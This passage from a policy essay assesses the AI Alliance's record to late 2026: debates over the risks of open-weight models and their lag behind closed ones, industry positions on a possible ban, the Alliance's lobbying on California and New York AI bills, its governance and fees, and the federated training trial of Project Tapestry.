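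These are researchers' tests, and there is less evidence of real-world harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at Dream, a security firm, found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes October, when a run of serious software flaws came to light, as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But Lambert was writing about AI models in general, and took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Nobody has yet shown how much damage would have been avoided if all the strongest models had been closed.

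### What a short lag does to the argument

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber benchmarks.

Across all abilities the gap is smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives four months in the following May. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was 93 days behind and the best American open model was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) had suggested that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen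 the lag, but so far they have lengthened it only slightly, if at all.

A short lag between closed and open models weakens both sides' arguments. Supporters of open weights can no longer say that open models are too weak to matter, because within months they can do most of what worried people about the closed ones. Supporters of closed models have to accept that keeping weights private gains only months, unless nearly every capable developer does the same. NTIA made this point about other countries in 2024, and it has more force now that the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, none of which was on the Alliance's launch list.

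An open model that is six months behind closed models adds few new abilities, so its marginal risk comes mostly from giving people unsupervised access to existing ones. That risk is large if the safeguards on closed models work well, because attackers first get the abilities when the open model is released. It is smaller if those safeguards often fail, because attackers already had access.

A gap of months can still help defenders. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when they can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent without the safeguards. Z.ai acted on a similar idea in August, when it limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios reported. By October, Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model. Seger and colleagues had recommended similar selective access in 2023, though partly as an alternative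 to open release.

### The companies' positions in July 2026

The debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to American ones, set off a new dispute in Washington that July. According to Anthropic, reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including IBM and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). It later had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

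The signatories make the safety argument far more fully than IBM and Meta did in 2023. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

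Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition for sharing open security tools. IBM joined it, but Meta was not among the founding partners. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* supports the case for openness with an incident at Hugging Face. During an intrusion, closed AI tools blocked the company's analysis because they could not distinguish its defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions, and contained the attack. This is one case, and Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, but the incident shows how safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders and how weak safeguards on an open model can help them.

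Anthropic did not sign the letter and was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its closed models. Amodei denied this in a statement for Anthropic and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

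Neither side wanted a ban, so the disagreement was mostly about who should have to produce evidence, and when. The letter's signatories would wait for demonstrated harm before restricting anything. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing first makes more sense for open weights, because nobody can take them back once harm has appeared. The signatories have the stronger argument on cyber defence, where the Hugging Face case suggests that defenders sometimes need a model they control. Mandatory testing would still allow such models if they passed. But Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means persuading the Chinese government to take part.

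## What the Alliance did with its promises

IBM and Meta set no deadlines in December 2023, so the Alliance missed none, but its six objectives can be compared with what it had done toward them about three years later. Most of that work appears on the Alliance's October 2026 project list.

| Objective in 2023 | What existed by late 2026 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tools, with a catalogue of vetted ones | Collections of evaluation tools, guides, a benchmark format | Partly |
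| Open foundation models | A model for the chip industry, open datasets, first trials of joint training | Partly |
| Software for more kinds of AI chip | A guide to existing chips and their software | Barely |
| Skills and research | A catalogue of teaching resources, work with the National Science Foundation's pilot | Partly |
| Informing the public and policymakers | User guides, statements against state bills, a trade association | Yes, mostly as advocacy |
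| Events and showcases | Demo nights, workshops, summit events | Yes |

The chip objective fared worst. The guide explains which software connects each chip to tools such as PyTorch, which helps programmers choose a chip, but it does not make switching away from Nvidia easier.

### Safety tools

The Alliance's project list doesn't include the promised catalogue of vetted tools by name. The closest entry is Evaluation Is for Everyone, which offers tools for testing the safety of AI applications and is meant to make them easy to find and use. A companion project, the Evaluation Reference Stack, packages software for writing and running such tests. The Alliance also has an introductory guide to trust and safety, and a common format for benchmarks of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The format, called CUBE, comes with a registry of compatible benchmarks.

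This should help a small company that does not know where to begin. But vetting means checking each tool against a standard and leaving out the ones that fail, and the Alliance's descriptions mention no such check. They also give no figures for users or downloads. The Alliance cites such figures when they are impressive, as it did with Llama's billion downloads, so use of these tools may well be modest. When companies decided in July 2026 to share open security tools, they did so through Nvidia's new coalition, which IBM joined.

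### Models, data and tests

SemiKong is a language model for the semiconductor industry. According to the AI Alliance, its main developers include Aitomatic, a small industrial AI company, and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The Alliance calls it "fully open", but this overstates its openness because the developers adapted it from Meta's Llama 3, whose licence restricts use much as Llama 2's did.

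Outsiders do not know what data went into many open-weight models. The Open Trusted Data Initiative addresses this problem with a catalogue of open datasets, similar to the catalogue the Alliance promised but for data. Each dataset has a trust score based on a standard set of facts about where it came from, what people have done to it since, and what it is useful for. A developer who trained only on such data could meet much of the Open Source Initiative's requirement for information about training data. Sean Hughes of ServiceNow, who helped to launch the project, presents it in his profile on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page as a way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act.

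GEO-Bench tests models that, like the one from IBM and NASA, work with satellite images and similar data. The first version came out in mid-2023, before the Alliance existed. A post on the AI Alliance's blog introduced GEO-Bench-2 in October 2025, with the stated aim of moving evaluation "From Performance to Capability".

All three projects are sensible and have a narrow purpose, but the Alliance's descriptions don't show how many people use them. Members did most of the building, which the phrase "start or enhance" allowed. The second objective also included highly capable models that work in many languages and with images or sound, but the project list contains no finished model of that kind.

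### Two state bills

The Alliance had promised to inform policymakers, and by 2024 it was campaigning over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and it would have let the state sue developers whose lack of reasonable care led to catastrophe.

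The Alliance publicly raised concerns about the bill in May 2024. That September, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, it argued for a veto. It said the bill's "undue burdens" on open-source development would chill innovation, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people rely more on proprietary systems. In its September statement, the Alliance did not name the provisions that would impose these burdens, or mention shutdown duties or computing thresholds.

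The shutdown duty was the obvious problem for open models, because nobody can recall them. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model took over responsibility for the result. The amendments solved the shutdown problem, but the original developer was still responsible when somebody altered a model for less.

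Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His objection is closer to IBM's "precision regulation" than to the Alliance's complaint about open source. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, so the industry did not split into open and closed camps over it. It is hard to tell how much the Alliance's statement mattered.

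New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The AI Alliance's letter to the state's legislative leaders was more specific than its statement on California. The Alliance objected that the bill made developers liable for "downstream uses they cannot control" and relied on "outdated metrics like FLOPs" (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) to decide which models to regulate. As a result, it warned, the bill would block the release of frontier open-source models in New York.

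The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, had written it with California's failure in mind. It covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, exempted universities and required no shutdown switch. These limits are a good reply to the claim that the bill would burden start-ups, although start-ups could still lose access to a model that a large company decided not to release.

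The Alliance's complaint about FLOPs is only partly right. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. But a threshold also exempts small developers from such a law, and the Alliance proposes no replacement in its summary of its letter. Its objection about releasing weights was stronger. A developer who publishes weights has to judge in advance what strangers might do with altered copies, so a ban on "unreasonable risk" gives a cautious company good reason not to publish.

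Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. These dropped the ban on release but kept the computing threshold, and brought the act close to SB 53, a transparency law that Newsom had signed that September. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet check the Alliance's prediction that it would drive talent and investment elsewhere.

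### Members, fees and boards

The Alliance also changed its legal form to suit this work, announcing in June 2025 that it had incorporated as two non-profits (AI Alliance, 2025). One is a research and education laboratory under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and allows them only limited lobbying. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which may lobby freely for its members' interests. The non-profits' boards were the Alliance's first, eighteen months after the founders promised a governing board at the launch. A steering committee of people from 20 member organisations does roughly the job the founders had intended for a technical oversight committee.

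The announcement called the laboratory "a registered 501(c)(3) organization". In late November 2026, a notice on the Alliance's blog page still described its application for charitable status as pending with the tax authorities.

Membership has grown from 57 organisations at the launch to more than 180 by June 2025 and more than 200 by April 2026. The number is a poor measure of how active members are, because joining originally committed nobody to anything. The trade association, however, charges fees. The AI Alliance's recruiting page for it, *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry*, offers "platinum" members a seat on the policy steering committee and "gold" members a vote for the policy committee, and lists neither for the two cheaper tiers. On policy, at least, members who pay more now have more influence, whereas Lazzaro had hoped in 2023 that members such as CERN and the universities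 would balance the big companies.

The same page warns that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and that regulation could block open models. The association plans a publicity campaign, explainers, and briefings for Congress and the administration. It also wants to write an AI counterpart to the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the Clinton administration's hands-off policy for the early internet.

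Under the 2025 plan, IBM's Anthony Annunziata and a representative from Meta would co-chair the boards of both the charity and the association. In April 2026 the AI Alliance still listed Meta's seats on the two boards as "To be announced", along with one for ETH Zurich. By August its *Leadership* page listed nobody from Meta on either board. Annunziata was chairman of the charity and the only person named for the association. The association still named Meta as a member in July, however.

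Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of neural networks, had joined the charity's board. He had left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and co-founded a start-up, AMI Labs. He became the Alliance's chief science advisor in April 2026, when it launched Project Tapestry, its most ambitious project.

### How Project Tapestry works

Tapestry is a plan for many organisations to train one foundation model together without handing over their data. LeCun justifies it in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* by arguing that "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory." A few companies still choose the data and design the model, and everyone else downloads the result. His argument is close to the criticism Widder, West and Whittaker made of open AI in 2023. It also goes further than the launch statement, which did not address who gets to shape a model before its release.

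The method is federated training, in which several sites train one model by exchanging weights while each site keeps its own data. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a planning meeting of about 30 people in Paris in May 2026, describes the training cycle.

1. **Start from a shared model.** The first one will be an existing open-weight model, according to the technical website, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. The consortium hopes to train its own once it has enough computing power, data and experience.
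2. **Train locally.** Each site gets a copy and continues training it on its own machines and data.
3. **Send back the changes.** The site returns only the differences between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. **Review and merge.** Maintainers check the changes and combine them. In the simplest method they take an average. Suppose that one weight stands at 0.50, and that training in India raises it to 0.56 while training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. The merged value is 0.52. Tapestry's designers want more than averaging, including a record of every contribution so that they can reverse a bad one.
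5. **Send out the improved model.** The sites receive it, and the cycle starts again.

At any point, a participant can adapt the shared model into a version it owns and controls, which the Alliance calls a sovereign derivative. For example, an Indian university might train one on court records it could never publish. Participants can also contribute data in other ways, such as letting the consortium train on a dataset without passing it on.

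Christopher Nguyen, who runs Aitomatic and is Tapestry's chief architect, calls the guiding principle "anti-capture", meaning that participants should not lose what they helped to build because "somebody changed their business model or their strategy". Nguyen named no company, but Meta had launched the closed Muse Spark a month before. The design does offer protection against such losses, since a site that has a copy of the weights can keep using them if its partners leave, though it would have to pay for further training itself.

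It protects the data less than it may seem to. Models memorise some of what they train on, so an attacker who sees a site's changes may be able to work out part of its data. One of the project's provisional working groups is to study such leaks and possible defences. One defence is secure aggregation, which uses cryptography so that the centre sees only the sum of everyone's changes. That conflicts with step 4, because maintainers cannot easily review or reverse a contribution they cannot see. The designers will have to find a compromise, or decide for each dataset whether privacy or oversight matters more.

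### The trial of September 2026

The first trial, Milestone Zero, finished on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen (India's publicly funded programme for AI in Indian languages), Monash University in Australia, and one each in Sydney and Virginia. In two proofs of concept, they trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, and no training data left its site.

The exchange worked, and it coped with interruptions. When one site dropped off, the other kept training with the latest update it had. But with total training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their models made the result about a third worse. This is probably because models trained separately on different data drift apart, and the average of two very different models can be worse than either. Merging more often limits the drift but needs faster and more reliable connections, which many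 of the institutions Tapestry is meant to attract will not have.

The Indian site also had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished its data first, and got little from its partner, merging only a couple of its updates. Such imbalances could cause engineering problems and also discourage the members Tapestry most needs, those with a lot of computing power, from taking part.

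The most awkward result concerned the Alliance's promise of models that reflect the values of the people who adapt them. The team continued training a model on culturally grounded material. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. For example, a model might agree on a questionnaire that adult children should care for their parents, but give a user who asks about a job abroad the same advice as before.

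The result means that survey scores alone are poor evidence that a model has adopted local values. It does not rule out cultural adaptation, because it applies only to further training on texts, and other methods, such as training on examples of good answers, may affect behaviour more. The Alliance deserves some credit for reporting the result prominently on the project's own page.

The next stage, from September to November 2026, was meant to connect more sites, work out how often unequal sites should merge, and close the gap between survey answers and behaviour. It was also meant to produce data rules that partners could sign. The Alliance's latest blog posts at the end of November included an event report and a reference design for Indian AI systems, but no new trial results.

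### What frontier scale would take

According to the roadmap, the consortium should train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and the model should first be used in industry and government in the first half of 2027. An attempt at frontier scale could begin in summer 2027 at the earliest, "contingent on compute, data, and capital thresholds". The Alliance gives no figures for those thresholds.

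The Alliance's fundraising targets for 2026 include more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, and donated computing worth 10,000 GPU-years, meaning the work of 10,000 AI chips running for a year. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours, or roughly 3,500 GPU-years, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. If the chips were comparable and Tapestry got all of them, it would have enough computing for nearly three training runs of that size. Such a run would have produced a serious model by the standards of 2024, but the leading companies have advanced a long way since then. The targets are for the whole Alliance, and partners may not have pledged any of the money or computing.

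The Alliance argues in its workshop report that there is "no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance", because people will not use a local model that is much weaker than a foreign one. By that standard, a small Tapestry model would fail at its purpose despite being a technical success. The standard is probably too strict, because a hospital or ministry may accept a somewhat weaker model if it can inspect the model and keep its records at home.

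A country that wants a strong model under its own control can also download the best open-weight model, which is only months behind the frontier, and adapt it. That is easier than joining Tapestry, so Tapestry has to offer something better. At the Paris workshop, Antoine Bosselut, who works on the Swiss open model Apertus, told participants that a coalition needs a reason to exist beyond producing another model. Tapestry's best reason is that its members would have a say in how the shared model is made, and access to what it learns from data that no single company could collect. The September trial came too early to test whether these benefits justify the extra cost and difficulty of training together.
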